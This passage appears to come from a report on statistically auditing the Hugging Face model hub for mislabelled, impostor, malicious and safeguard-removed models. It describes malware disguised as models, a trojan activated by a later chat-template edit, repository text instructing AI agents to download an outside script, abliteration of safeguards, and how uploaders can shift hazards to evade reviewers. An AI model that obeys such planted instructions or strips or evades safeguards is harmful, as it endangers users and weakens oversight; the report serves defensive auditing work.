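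*Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports a much higher rate for adapters. The researchers searched for adapters for two base models, one from the Llama family and one from Mistral, and drew 40 at random from each set of results. Of the 80 adapters, 62 loaded, and 41 of those (66%) had a base mismatch. The rate was 43% for Llama and 96% for Mistral. The search method may explain part of the high overall rate, since searching by name can also return adapters made for another version of the same model.

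The 18 adapters that didn't load add more uncertainty. The mismatch rate across all 80 would be 51% if none of them had a mismatch and 74% if all of them did.

### Impostors

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a repository that posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The security company identified it on 7 May. The uploader had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to the real documentation, but added instructions to run a program that installed a password stealer on Windows computers.

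The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. Hugging Face has since removed the repository. HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account with nearly the same malicious program, uploaded 13 days earlier.

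The counterfeit Qwen2 models of October were part of a larger campaign. Antipov reports that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The most popular, qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, although Pluto cautions that this is not the number of infected servers. It contained a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner instead of a model. After Hugging Face removed the accounts behind the first wave, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

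Some fake models are easy to spot because they contain no weights. The repository with a reverse shell that had 108 downloads in March was also a fake Qwen2. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) lists its pickle file at 10.2 KB, far too small for a language model. The account behind the fake Llama model of 24 November uploaded another model five hours later, also without weights, and ThreatRoundup reports that Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Checking that the weights exist and have a plausible size would have caught all three without running any code.

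Impostors seem to be much rarer than licence errors. In 2025, researchers compared the names of 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with those of the 100 most downloaded and identified 1,574 potentially malicious lookalikes. Of these, 10.4% had suspicious or harmful characteristics, which is about 164 models, or 160 per million models checked. A random sample of 400 would miss all of them 94% of the time. The comparison leaves out imitations of models outside the top 100, such as newly released ones.

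An organisation can prove its identity to Hugging Face by showing that it controls a web domain. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that only 199 of 6,243 organisations had done so. If verification is still that uncommon, an account's lack of verification is only weak evidence that it belongs to an impostor.

### Testing whether a model is the one named

If a repository claims to hold an exact copy of a published model, a reviewer can compare checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Matching checksums confirm the claim, but a mismatch doesn't prove that the model is mislabelled, because converting or compressing a model also changes its files. When checksums differ, the reviewer can compare the models' weights. The tool in *modelDNA* compares a sample of the weights and assigns each pair of models to one of eight classes with a probability,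 though it can also return no verdict.

Reviewers who can only send prompts to a model have to test its answers. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask the model for random numbers or strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases, so the answers act as a fingerprint.

Suppose a substitute gives an answer that would be very unusual for the real model with probability q. As with prompts that might reveal a backdoor, m independent answers all miss it with probability (1 − q)^m, which is at most e^(−qm). To keep the chance of missing the substitute to δ or less, the reviewer needs

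m = ln(1/δ)/q queries, rounded up.

| Chance that one answer exposes the substitute | 5% chance of a miss | 1% chance of a miss | 0.1% chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 10% | 30 | 47 | 70 |
| 1% | 300 | 461 | 691 |

An online service might send only some requests to the substitute model. If it sends 20% of them, the reviewer needs five times as many queries.

The real model will occasionally give an unusual answer too. If the probability of this is *a* per query, the chance of a false alarm in *m* queries is at most *m* × *a*. Keeping the false-alarm rate to 5% in a 30-query test requires *a* to be at most about 0.17%. To meet this limit, reviewers first have to collect many answers from a trusted copy.

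Zhang and colleagues tested 17 models through a commercial service. With eight queries, their method scored 0.99 at telling a substitute from the real model, where guessing would score 0.5. However, 54 of the 272 possible pairs were hard to tell apart, including pairs of closely related models. This could seriously limit the method's use on a hub, where a mislabelled model may be a fine-tune of the model it is labelled as.

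A difference in answers does not prove that a model is mislabelled. When several companies served the same open model, the method could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers because their compression and software differed. Hub reviewers should therefore compress the trusted copy the same way as the suspect model before comparing them.

### When removed safeguards count as a hazard

The figure of more than 6,500 models that Stokel-Walker reported for July is a count of tags. Tags are an imperfect measure, since an uploader can remove a model's safeguards without tagging it, or tag a model that still refuses many requests. The count also depends on the definition:

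| Definition of the hazard | Known number |
|---|---|
| A tag such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" | More than 6,500, about 0.2% of the hub |
| A compressed copy of a model without safeguards | 8,164 identified by 10a Labs |
| A refusal rate below a set limit | Not measured across the hub |
| Marketing for cyberattacks | Several examples, but no full count |
| A confirmed breach of the hub's policy | One reported removal in October |

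People disagree about whether a model counts as a hazard once its safeguards are removed, or only if it was designed for attacks, which is the standard in Hugging Face's ban. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing models without them to everyone creates an obvious risk. Anthropic found in September that the open model GLM-5.3 exploited known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts and, in separate tests with its safeguards removed, complied with every harmful request.

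Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the safeguard-removal tool Heretic, says it only "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish the technique behind abliteration, says he feels "a bit torn".

Both definitions have drawbacks. If a model counts as hazardous whenever its safeguards have been removed, a small model for writing fiction counts the same as a capable hacking model. If the model must be designed for attacks, its classification depends largely on the uploader's description, which the uploader can change in a minute. In October, Hugging Face removed one abliterated version of GLM-5.3 but left up another from the same account.

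Reviewers can record a model's tag, measured refusal rate, capabilities and advertised purpose separately, and leave the body that sets the policy to decide which combinations count as hazards. They also need to compare the refusal rate with the base model's, because a model that nobody trained to refuse may comply with harmful requests even though no safeguards were removed. The measured rate is only an estimate. If a model refuses 15 of 200 harmful requests, or 7.5%, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 12%, so the test would not show whether the true rate is below 10%.

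### Two reviewers and an "undetermined" category

A review of 400 repositories for changed licences could work like this:

1. Before drawing the sample, write a rubric that defines "mislabelled", "correct" and "undetermined" and lists the evidence required for each. *Economies of Open Intelligence* has a useful model in its instructions to annotators. They count a model as derived from another if it uses the other model's weights, but not if it only shares the same architecture or code.
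2. Try the rubric on repositories outside the sample, revise it, and then leave it unchanged.
3. Have two reviewers judge every sampled repository without seeing each other's answers.
4. Calculate their agreement before they discuss any cases.
5. Send disagreements to an adjudicator, who can also choose "undetermined".

Suppose the two reviewers gave these answers:

| First reviewer | Second: mislabelled | Second: correct | Second: undetermined |
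|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 40 | 6 | 6 |
| Correct | 8 | 290 | 12 |
| Undetermined | 4 | 14 | 20 |

They agree on 350 of the 400 repositories, or 87.5%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because both reviewers call most repositories correct. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

If the reviewers had chosen their answers at random, but given each answer as often as they actually did, they would have agreed 62.7% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.875 − 0.627)/(1 − 0.627), or about 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

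Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare faults. If each reviewer marks eight repositories as mislabelled and they have four in common, they agree on 98% of the sample, but kappa is only 0.49. They agree on a third of the 12 repositories that at least one of them marked. A high kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, because two reviewers who trust a copied model card will both accept a mislabelled model as genuine.

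Suppose that after adjudication, 48 repositories are mislabelled, 320 are correct and 32 are undetermined. Counting the undetermined cases as correct gives a rate of 12%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 16%. Counting them as mislabelled gives 20%, with an interval from about 16% to 24%. The review should report both rates and an overall range of 9% to 24%. Leaving out the undetermined cases would give 13%, but this assumes they are mislabelled as often as the rest.

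If the tolerable rate were 15%, this review could not show whether the hub met it. A larger sample would narrow both intervals, but if the same share of cases remained undetermined, the two rates would still be eight points apart. To close that gap, reviewers would need better evidence, such as the weights of a missing parent model or a reply from the licence holder.

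## How to divide reviewers' hours

Tracing the parent of a mislabelled model takes hours that reviewers could spend looking for malware. At ten minutes per model, 1,667 hours are enough for 10,000 reviews, and the best way to divide those hours depends on the aim. Reviewers who only want to catch hazards should review the groups where hazards are most common. Those who want to estimate the total also need to sample large groups where hazards are rare, because one hazard found there may represent hundreds in the whole group.

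### Neyman allocation

Reviewers can divide a hub's models into strata, groups that they sample separately. The PCAOB notes that auditors may need a smaller sample if they first separate items into fairly uniform groups, for example by recorded value or by the controls that apply to them. Reviewers can likewise group models by downloads or by the scanners that cover their file format.

Suppose stratum h contains N_h models, a share p_h of them are hazards, and reviewers draw n_h at random. To estimate the number of hazards in the stratum, they multiply the share in the sample by N_h. The variance of that estimate, which measures how much it would differ from one sample to the next, is approximately

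N_h² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h.

Adding up the strata gives the variance of the estimated total for the hub. One more review in stratum h lowers it by about N_h² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h². If a review costs c_h hours, the reduction per hour is that amount divided by c_h. As long as an hour reduces the variance more in one stratum than in another, reviewers can improve the estimate by moving time there. At the best allocation the reduction per hour is therefore the same everywhere, which means that

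n_h is proportional to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)/c_h).

*Optimal sampling for design-based estimators of regression models* (2021) gives the allocation rule for when every item takes the same effort to sample. This rule is called Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. *Index-Assisted Stratified Sampling for Online Aggregation* (2026) derives a version for database queries in which the effort varies.

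The table applies the formula to a hypothetical hub with 1,250 hazards among 3.27 million models, assuming that every review takes the same time and that reviewers recognise every hazard they open.

| Stratum | Models | Expected prevalence | Hazards | N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)) | Reviews out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a scanner | 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 7,000 | 2,990 |
| Risky but unflagged | 220,000 | 0.1% | 220 | 6,950 | 2,970 |
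| All others | 3,000,000 | 0.001% | 30 | 9,490 | 4,050 |

The last stratum gets 40% of the reviews although it holds only 2.4% of the hazards. Reviewers would open one in every 741 models there, so each hazard they found would add 741 to the estimate, compared with about 17 for each hazard found among the flagged models.

Differences in review time can change the allocation considerably. If a flagged model took 30 minutes to review instead of ten, and the others still took ten, the same 1,667 hours would cover about 1,420 reviews of flagged models, 2,430 of risky ones and 3,320 of the rest. The number of flagged models reviewed would fall by about half.

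Reviewers have to guess each stratum's prevalence before they start. Moderate errors do limited damage, because the formula uses a square root. If prevalence in the last stratum were ten times the guess, its weight should have been only about three times as large. A guess of zero is worse, because that stratum would get no reviews and nobody would discover the error. The PCAOB's rule that every item should have an opportunity to be selected guards against this.

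The formula can also assign more reviews to a stratum than it has members, as *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators* (2025) points out. With 200,000 reviews, the flagged stratum would get about 59,700, but it contains only 50,000 models. Reviewers should review all 50,000 and reapply the formula to divide the remaining 150,000 reviews among the other strata. *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation* (2021) proves that this procedure is optimal.

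### Four ways to spend 10,000 reviews

| Plan | Expected catches | Standard error of the estimated total | Hazards still possible in the largest stratum if its sample is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged models only | 200 | No estimate for the hub | No limit |
| Neyman allocation | 63 | 232 | 2,200 |
| In proportion to stratum size | 4 | 633 | 980 |
| Largest stratum only | 0.1 | No estimate for the hub | 900 |

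Reviewing only flagged models catches three times as many hazards as Neyman allocation and 50 times as many as proportional sampling. When the aim is to catch hazards, the ten-thousandth review of a flagged model is as likely to find one as the first, so reviewers have no reason to look elsewhere until they run out of flagged models. But this plan can't be used to estimate how many hazards are in the other 3.22 million models, because its results would be the same whether those models contained 250 hazards or 250,000.

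Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the total. Proportional sampling would need about 73,000 reviews to match it. But proportional sampling is better for certifying the largest stratum, because it puts about 9,170 reviews there instead of 4,050.

In the Neyman plan, the sample from the largest stratum would contain no hazards 96% of the time. Reviewers would then underestimate the standard error, getting about 178 instead of 232, because a stratum with no finds appears to have no variance. They should report the limit of 2,200 hazards for that stratum alongside the estimate.

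### Sampling in proportion to downloads

All four plans treat a model that nobody uses the same as one with a million downloads. Auditors face a similar problem with small and large invoices, and one solution is monetary unit sampling. The auditor draws dollars at random and examines the invoice each dollar belongs to, so a $10,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to come up as a $100 one. Hub reviewers could draw downloads at random and inspect the model downloaded each time.

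Sampling repositories in proportion to downloads can take far less time than reviewing them from the most downloaded down. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, observe that an auditor who wants complete certainty should examine transactions from the largest down and stop when the remainder is too small to matter. On Hugging Face in August, reviewing the 44,000 most downloaded repositories and finding no hazards would have shown that hazards accounted for at most 0.8% of downloads, after about 7,400 hours of work. A reviewer who accepts 95% confidence could reach the same limit by making 373 random draws in proportion to downloads and finding no hazards. That would take at most 62 hours, because popular models would come up repeatedly and need only one review each.

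The 0.8% is a share of downloads, not of models. Suppose reviewers make 1,000 draws and two hit hazards, one accounting for a thousandth of all downloads and the other for a millionth. The estimated share of downloads going to hazards is 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%.

To estimate the number of hazardous models from the same draws, reviewers have to correct for the fact that popular models were more likely to come up. They do this with inverse-probability weights. If a model's chance of selection in each draw is π, and reviewers make m draws, each find counts as

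1/(m × π) hazards.

The popular hazard counts as one and the obscure hazard as 1,000, for an estimated total of 1,001, or about 0.03% of a hub of 3.27 million models. Nearly all of the estimate comes from the one obscure hazard, so it is very uncertain, and sampling by downloads is a poor way to count hazardous models that few people use.

Weights cannot correct for models with no chance of selection. Sampling by downloads could have found only six of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case detected, because the other 35 had no downloads yet. New uploads with no downloads therefore need their own stratum or a minimum chance of selection.

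*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses every day to estimate the share of views going to content that breaks a given rule. Each item's sampling weight is its view count multiplied by a risk score from a safety model, plus a small constant so that low-scoring items can still be selected. A language model labels the selected items, and staff check some of its decisions. Including the risk score in the weights raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone.

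Relying too heavily on the scores can make estimates less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, Dobi and colleagues found that multiplying views by the score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Squaring the score first narrowed it by roughly another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with very small chances of selection dominated the estimate. Making the scores less accurate widened the interval by up to 63% but left the estimates practically unbiased. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) adds that a simple random sample can be more precise than one based on very bad predictions.

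Skalnes and Oberst also give a method that fixes the sample size while keeping each item's intended chance of selection. A common way to sample with unequal probabilities is to select each item independently, which leaves the sample size to chance. A team that planned 10,000 reviews could easily draw 150 too many, or 25 hours of unplanned work. In large samples, the fixed-size method's variance is never higher than that of independent selection, and it can be much lower when the predictions are poor.

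Download counts are only a rough measure of exposure. Uploaders can inflate them, as one posing as OpenAI almost certainly did in May, and one download may serve a single student or a whole company.

### Flagged models in other people's software

References to a model in software indicate exposure that download counts do not capture. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 flagged models and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. They found 21,313 references in 5,040 code repositories. On Hugging Face, 657 of the flagged models (3.9%) appeared in at least one Space, a web application that visitors can use without downloading anything.

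Flagged models also become the basis for new ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that 136 of the flagged models (0.8%) had been fine-tuned into 419 others, with a total of 22,963 downloads. Only 43 of the 419 were flagged themselves. The sentiment classifier with 655,000 downloads had 24 derivatives, and only four of them had switched to SafeTensors, a weight format that cannot run code.

A reviewing body could use these results to decide which models to review first. Reviewing all 16,977 flagged models for ten minutes each would take about 2,830 hours, while reviewing only the 3,757 with references would take about 626 hours. The models without references may still have users, because the search could not cover private code.

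Hugging Face's test model has the most references, 976 in 350 repositories, but these are mainly in automated tests, so reference counts also don't measure the number of victims. However, Nguyen and colleagues found no evidence that developers in the projects whose code they analysed in detail verified where a model came from or made it safe before loading it. If a flagged model with many references turns out to be malicious, the projects that use it are unlikely to stop it.

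### Combining scanner scores with human reviews

Scanners can score every model on a hub, but their scores contain errors. Reviewers are more reliable but can check only a small sample. The difference estimator combines the two. It takes the average score across the hub and corrects it by the average difference between the reviewers' verdicts and the scores in a random sample:

estimated prevalence = average score for all N models + average of (verdict − score) for the n reviewed models.

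A verdict is 1 for a hazard and 0 otherwise. Machine learning researchers call this method prediction-powered inference. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that its basic formula is identical to one survey statisticians published in 1976. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are, as long as they do not depend on the sample. A scanner trained on the reviewed models would break that condition, but researchers can avoid this problem by splitting the sample.

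The method works well for common faults. Suppose software marks 55% of a hub's models as having a licence error, and reviewers check 400 models at random. The software marked 222 of these, 32 of them wrongly, and missed ten errors. The average correction is (10 − 32)/400, or −5.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 49.5%, with a 95% margin of about 3.1 points. The reviewers' verdicts alone would give 50%, with a margin of 4.9 points. Without the software, reviewers would need to check about 980 models to reach the 3.1-point margin.

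For rare hazards, the same method can make the estimate worse. On the hypothetical hub, 49,000 of the 50,000 flags are false alarms. If every flag counts as a prediction that the model is a hazard, the total estimated from a random sample of 10,000 has a standard error of about 4,000, compared with about 640 using only the reviewers' verdicts. Giving each flagged model a score of 2% instead of 100% reduces the standard error to about 630, which is only slightly better than ignoring the scanner. Mozer describes a refined version of the estimator that gives the predictions less weight when they are poor. This also keeps them from making the estimate worse, but it cannot make a weak scanner informative.

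With hazards this rare, scores are much more useful for choosing which models to review than for adjusting the estimate. Stratifying by the same scanner flags and using Neyman allocation gives a standard error of 232. Reviewers can also use scores for both purposes. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) shows that human work should go disproportionately to the strata where the machine's errors vary most. If reviewers sample models with unequal probabilities, they have to weight each correction by the inverse of the model's selection probability, as *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) does for survey data.

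A correction that is accurate on average across the hub can still bias comparisons between groups within it. If the licence software overstates errors by ten points among adapters and by one point among fine-tunes, applying the average correction to both would leave the difference between them off by nine points. Mozer shows that collecting more labels does not reduce this bias. Comparing groups requires a separate correction for each.

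All these methods require that some of the reviewed models be chosen at random. If people opened only flagged models, the 250 hazards outside the flagged group could never enter the correction, and the estimate would be too low however many flags they checked. Ma and Zhao allow predictions to determine what people examine next, but require the certified conclusion to rest on real evaluations. They prove that a bad predictor can then waste effort without making the certificate invalid. They also construct a case in which a procedure that treats predictions as measurements is certain to certify the wrong candidate without examining anything.

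Shekhar and colleagues extend the confidence sequences described earlier to samples with unequal probabilities, so reviewers can check the limit after every item. Their method also estimates how closely the scores match the verdicts. In simulations, accurate scores greatly reduced the number of items an auditor had to examine, and scores unrelated to the truth had little influence on the method.

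### Accounts and model families

Reviewing all of an account's uploads may take less time per model than reviewing unrelated models, because uploads from one account often share code and documentation. But if hazards cluster in a few accounts, sampling whole accounts makes the sample less informative.

The 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found came from about 20 accounts. One account had uploaded nine and another six. Suppose reviewers had opened a random 10% of the models in that scan, or all models from a random 10% of the accounts:

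| | 10% of models | 10% of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the estimated total | 19 | 39 |
| Chance of finding none of the 41 | 1.3% | 12% |

Sampling by account roughly doubles the standard error, so the variance is about four times as large. To get the factor of four, square the number of malicious models in each account, add the squares to get 167, and divide by 41. Reviewing whole accounts is therefore worthwhile for estimation only if it cuts the time per model to about a quarter.

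Finding no hazards is also weaker evidence when reviewers sample whole accounts instead of individual models. If they draw 20 accounts at random and find no hazards in the 400 models those accounts contain, they have 20 independent observations, not 400. By the exact formula, at 95% confidence, up to 14% of accounts could still contain a hazard.

Reviewers can catch more hazards when the hazards cluster within accounts. A random 1% of the models in the scan would include 0.4 of the 41 hazards on average. If reviewers followed up every find by checking the rest of the account, they would catch about 1.6, four times as many. They can still base the estimate on the individually sampled models alone and use the follow-up finds only to remove hazards.

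Some faults, such as an unsafe file format or a licence that drops the parent's restrictions, pass from a parent model to its derivatives, so one review of a popular base model can identify many derivatives to check. But reviews of fine-tunes of the same base partly repeat each other. If reviewers check 20 models from each of 20 families, and faults within a family have a correlation of 0.2, the 400 reviews give only about as much information as 400/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or 83, independent ones. Reviewers would learn more by checking two models from each of 200 families.

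### An allocation procedure

A reviewing body that wants to catch hazards and make a defensible statement about the rest of the hub can divide its time in four steps. The numbers apply to the hypothetical hub and its 10,000 reviews.

1. **Review the most exposed models in full.** Opening the 1,000 models with the most downloads or references takes 167 hours. Sampling error then no longer applies to the models where a single hazard would do the most damage.

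2. **Reserve a random share.** Another 3,000 reviews go to unflagged models that reviewers draw at random, using a sample size fixed in advance. If this sample is clean, up to about 3,200 hazards could remain among the 3.22 million unflagged models. Lowering that limit to 1,000 would take about 9,650 reviews, almost the whole budget, so the body has to decide how much the limit is worth to it.

3. **Spend the rest where reviewers expect to find the most harm per hour.** If downloads stand in for harm, the value of reviewing a model is its chance of being a hazard, multiplied by its downloads and by the chance that reviewers would recognise the hazard, then divided by the hours the review takes. A body could give extra weight to more serious hazards, such as password stealers.

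4. **Update after each batch.** Reviewers replace their initial guesses with what they have found and recalculate the value of the next hour.

The third step can produce a different order from the scanner's. These examples use invented figures:

| Review | Chance of a hazard | Monthly downloads | Chance of recognising it | Hours | Harmful downloads found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged model with few users | 2% | 50 | 90% | 1/6 | 5 |
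| Popular, risky unflagged model | 0.1% | 100,000 | 90% | 1/2 | 180 |
| Very popular ordinary model | 0.001% | 1,000,000 | 90% | 1/6 | 54 |
| Backdoor test of a very popular model | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 10% | 4 | 2.5 |

The flagged model is 20 times as likely to be a hazard as the risky unflagged one, but reviewing the flagged model is worth far less because hardly anyone uses it. The backdoor test comes last because it is slow and usually fails to detect backdoors. It could move up the list if the detector improved, but not if reviewers only spent more hours with the current one.

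If the 6,000 remaining reviews all went to flagged models, they would catch about 120 hazards. That is 80 fewer than if every review went to flagged models, but this plan also covers the most popular models and gives an upper limit on the number of hazards among unflagged models.

To estimate the total number of hazards, reviewers count each hazard found in the full review or the targeted search once. They extrapolate from the random sample only to the unflagged models outside those two groups. Similarly, the PCAOB has auditors add the errors found in fully examined items to the errors projected from a sample.

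Updating the expected hazard rate as results come in can change how reviewers spend much of their time. Suppose they expected 2% of flagged models to be hazards and gave that guess the weight of 100 reviews. If they find two hazards in the first 500 flagged models, the new estimate is (2 + 2)/(100 + 500), or 0.67%. Another hour on flagged models is then worth a third of what they had assumed, and popular unflagged models may be the better choice. Reviewers should keep the random share at its planned size as they make these changes. If they also want to use later batches to estimate undetected hazards, they have to record each model's chance of selection when they draw it, because the weights depend on it.

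## Models that change after review and uploaders who respond to it

The hub keeps changing while reviewers update their estimates after each batch. Uploaders add about 3,000 repositories a day and replace files in existing ones, and they may respond to the review. A certificate for a list dated 26 November therefore covers only the file versions online that day. If an uploader commits a new version an hour later, the certificate doesn't cover it, even though the repository has the same name, page and download count.

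### The Mir2k timeline

The Mir2k account, which hid a Windows trojan in two language models in November 2026, shows how much can change in a few days.

| Date | Event | What a reviewer could have found that day |
|---|---|---|
| 22 November | Mir2k creates 14 repositories and uploads the first model, with a clean chat template | The hidden program, but only by checking the data after the weights |
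| 24 November | Mir2k uploads the second model, also with a clean template | The same |
| 26 November | Mir2k changes both templates twice, activating the attack; Düzgün's scan detects it | The malicious instruction, by reading the template |
| 27 November | Düzgün publishes the findings while both models are still online | The same |
| 28 November | Faisal reports that Hugging Face has disabled the repositories | Nothing, unless someone had kept a copy |

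On 25 November, the templates were still clean, but a reviewer who compared each file's length with the length declared in its header would have found extra data. Düzgün knew of no earlier public report of an attack that combined a program hidden after the weights with a template activated days later. By 27 November, the two models had 1,488 and 458 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup. Copies from before 26 November contain the trojan but not the instruction that activates it.

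Running the models in a monitored environment would not have helped before the change, because loading them doesn't start the trojan. Ali and Case note that their monitor, ModelShield, can also miss an attack that starts only on a particular input, condition or date.

### Which reviews a change should reopen

KIberblick advises teams to record the commit and checksum of each model they have checked, use exactly that file, and check every new version again. A matching checksum shows that the file is the one they reviewed, but the file may still contain hazards that the reviewer missed.

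Repeating every test after every change would be wasteful. A corrected spelling mistake in a model card doesn't call for a four-hour backdoor test.

| What changed | Reviews to repeat |
|---|---|
| Chat template | Malicious code, prohibited behaviour, and any backdoor test that used the template |
| Weights | Backdoors, identity and base model, prohibited behaviour, and the code scan of the file |
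| Configuration or Python files | Malicious code, and behaviour if the change affects how the model runs |
| Model card, licence or repository name | False labels |
| A parent model's licence | False labels in the models derived from it |
| The scanner or its rules | Files that the old version cleared, even if they haven't changed |

In GGUF files, the template and the weights share a file, so changing one line of the template changes the checksum of the whole multi-gigabyte file. In the Safetensors and PyTorch formats, the template is usually a separate file. A reviewer who records a separate checksum for the weights can tell whether the slow tests of the weights need repeating. Checking templates takes little enough compute to do at every change. Düzgün's scan read 572,184 templates without running any models.

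Some attacks can change without any commit to the repository. Three of the five repositories from November contained instructions for AI agents to download a script from an outside website, and Düzgün couldn't recover the script. Whoever controlled that website could have replaced the script at any time without changing the checksums on Hugging Face. If a model fetches code from elsewhere, reviewers can't certify what it will do by checking its files.

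### How quickly a certificate ages

After 10,000 clean reviews, a certificate rules out 980 or more hazards on the dated list. About three times that many repositories are uploaded each day, so if every new one could be a hazard, the limit would no longer apply to the live hub by the next morning. At Ali and Case's rate of 390 malicious models per million uploads, about 1.2 would arrive each day, and it would take more than two years for another 980 to arrive. How long a certificate stays useful therefore depends on how fast new hazards arrive, which reviewers can't estimate from a sample of old files.

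A reviewing body could use such an estimate to set an expiry date, but it should also allow for changes to repositories already on the list. Mir2k's two models would have been on a list from 25 November, so counting only new repositories would have missed the change that activated them.

### Hazards arriving and hazards present

Over a long period with steady arrivals, the number of hazards online at one time is

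number online = arrivals per day × average days online.

If one hazard arrives each day and stays for three days, about three are online at any time. A study that tests every upload for 42 days would correctly count about 42 hazards, while a snapshot on the last day would correctly count about three.

Ali and Case's first scan covered 42 days of uploads and found 41 malicious models, about one a day. Their later scan had found 105 by 19 August, which is also about one a day if it started where the first ended. These are minimum rates, because ModelShield missed some malicious models and may not have tested every upload.

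The date of a snapshot matters when hazards don't stay online long. Düzgün's five repositories were uploaded between 21 and 24 November, and Faisal reported their removal on the 28th. A scan of the whole hub on 20 or 30 November would have found none of them. But Düzgün's scan found far fewer hazards than Ali and Case's mainly because the two targeted different attacks, and short stays cannot explain the gap. Of the 41 models Ali and Case found, 29 were still online in September, at least 119 days after their upload. Even if the other 12 had disappeared immediately, the average stay would be at least 84 days. If one such model arrived each day, at least 84 would eventually be online at once, so a snapshot able to detect them would find more than the 42-day study did.

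A snapshot also overrepresents hazards that last. Suppose half of all hazards stay online for one day and half for 99 days. On a typical day, 99% of the hazards online will be the 99-day kind. A reviewer who studied only that day's snapshot would learn little about one-day hazards, even though they make up half of all arrivals.

Ali and Case describe four of the malicious models as real-world malware:

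| Model | Time from upload to detection | Downloads at detection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 with a reverse shell | Three days | 108 | Removed within two days of the report |
| Supposed adapter that sent out system data | Not stated | Not stated | Flagged as unsafe, but still accessible on 5 May |
| Fake version of MiniLM, a small text model | Within one hour | 126 | Not stated |
| Fake Llama that stole login details | Three hours | Not stated | Disabled after the report |

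The fake MiniLM had more downloads in its first hour than the fake Qwen2 had in three days, so fast detection doesn't guarantee low exposure. Some of the downloads may have come from scanners, since a runtime monitor has to fetch a model to test it.

A hazard's time online includes the wait for removal as well as the wait for detection. The fake Qwen2 was online for up to five days. Detecting it within an hour would have cut that to about two days, and reducing it further would have required faster removal. For the supposed adapter, the main problem was removal. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, notes that the hub had already flagged it when she reported it on 5 May. Because Hugging Face had removed the other real-world case from that scan, the adapter must be the one still online in September.

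### When uploaders know where reviewers look

The calculations so far have treated the hazards as fixed before the draw, but an uploader who learns the review rates can choose where to put the next hazard. Researchers study this as an inspection game. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines such a game as a model of an inspector checking someone who may have an interest in breaking the rules. The inspector tries to find a scheme that makes following the rules the better choice. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) presents the problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing.

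Let r be the chance that reviewers open an upload and Se the chance that they then recognise the hazard. The uploader's risk of detection is r × Se. If every group of models offers the same gain, the uploader does best by choosing the group with the lowest r × Se.

Suppose a hub receives 1,000 pickle models and 2,000 other models a day. Reviewers recognise 80% of the hazards in pickle models and 40% of those in the rest, and they have time for 300 reviews. All these figures are invented.

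| Plan | Detection risk, pickle models | Detection risk, other models | Risk the uploader can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 reviews on pickle models | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| The same review rate for both | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| 60 pickle models and 240 others | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The first plan is best if hazards keep appearing in pickle models, and worst if uploaders move. The third has the highest minimum chance of detection because it leaves uploaders no easier group to move to. Unlike Neyman allocation, it doesn't assume that hazards stay where they are. A minimum review rate for every group prevents the zero in the first row and gives reviewers a chance to notice that uploaders have moved.

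Gains are rarely equal. If an undetected hazard gains G and detection costs the uploader L, the expected gain is

G × (1 − r × Se) − L × r × Se.

Suppose a malicious pickle model would get 300 downloads, any other malicious model would get 100, and detection carries no penalty beyond lost downloads. Under the first plan, the uploader can expect 228 downloads in the pickle group and 100 in the other, so the uploader stays with pickle. In this case the first plan, which reviews no models in the second group, is the most effective of the three. Balancing the detection risks between the two groups would raise the uploader's expected downloads to 286.

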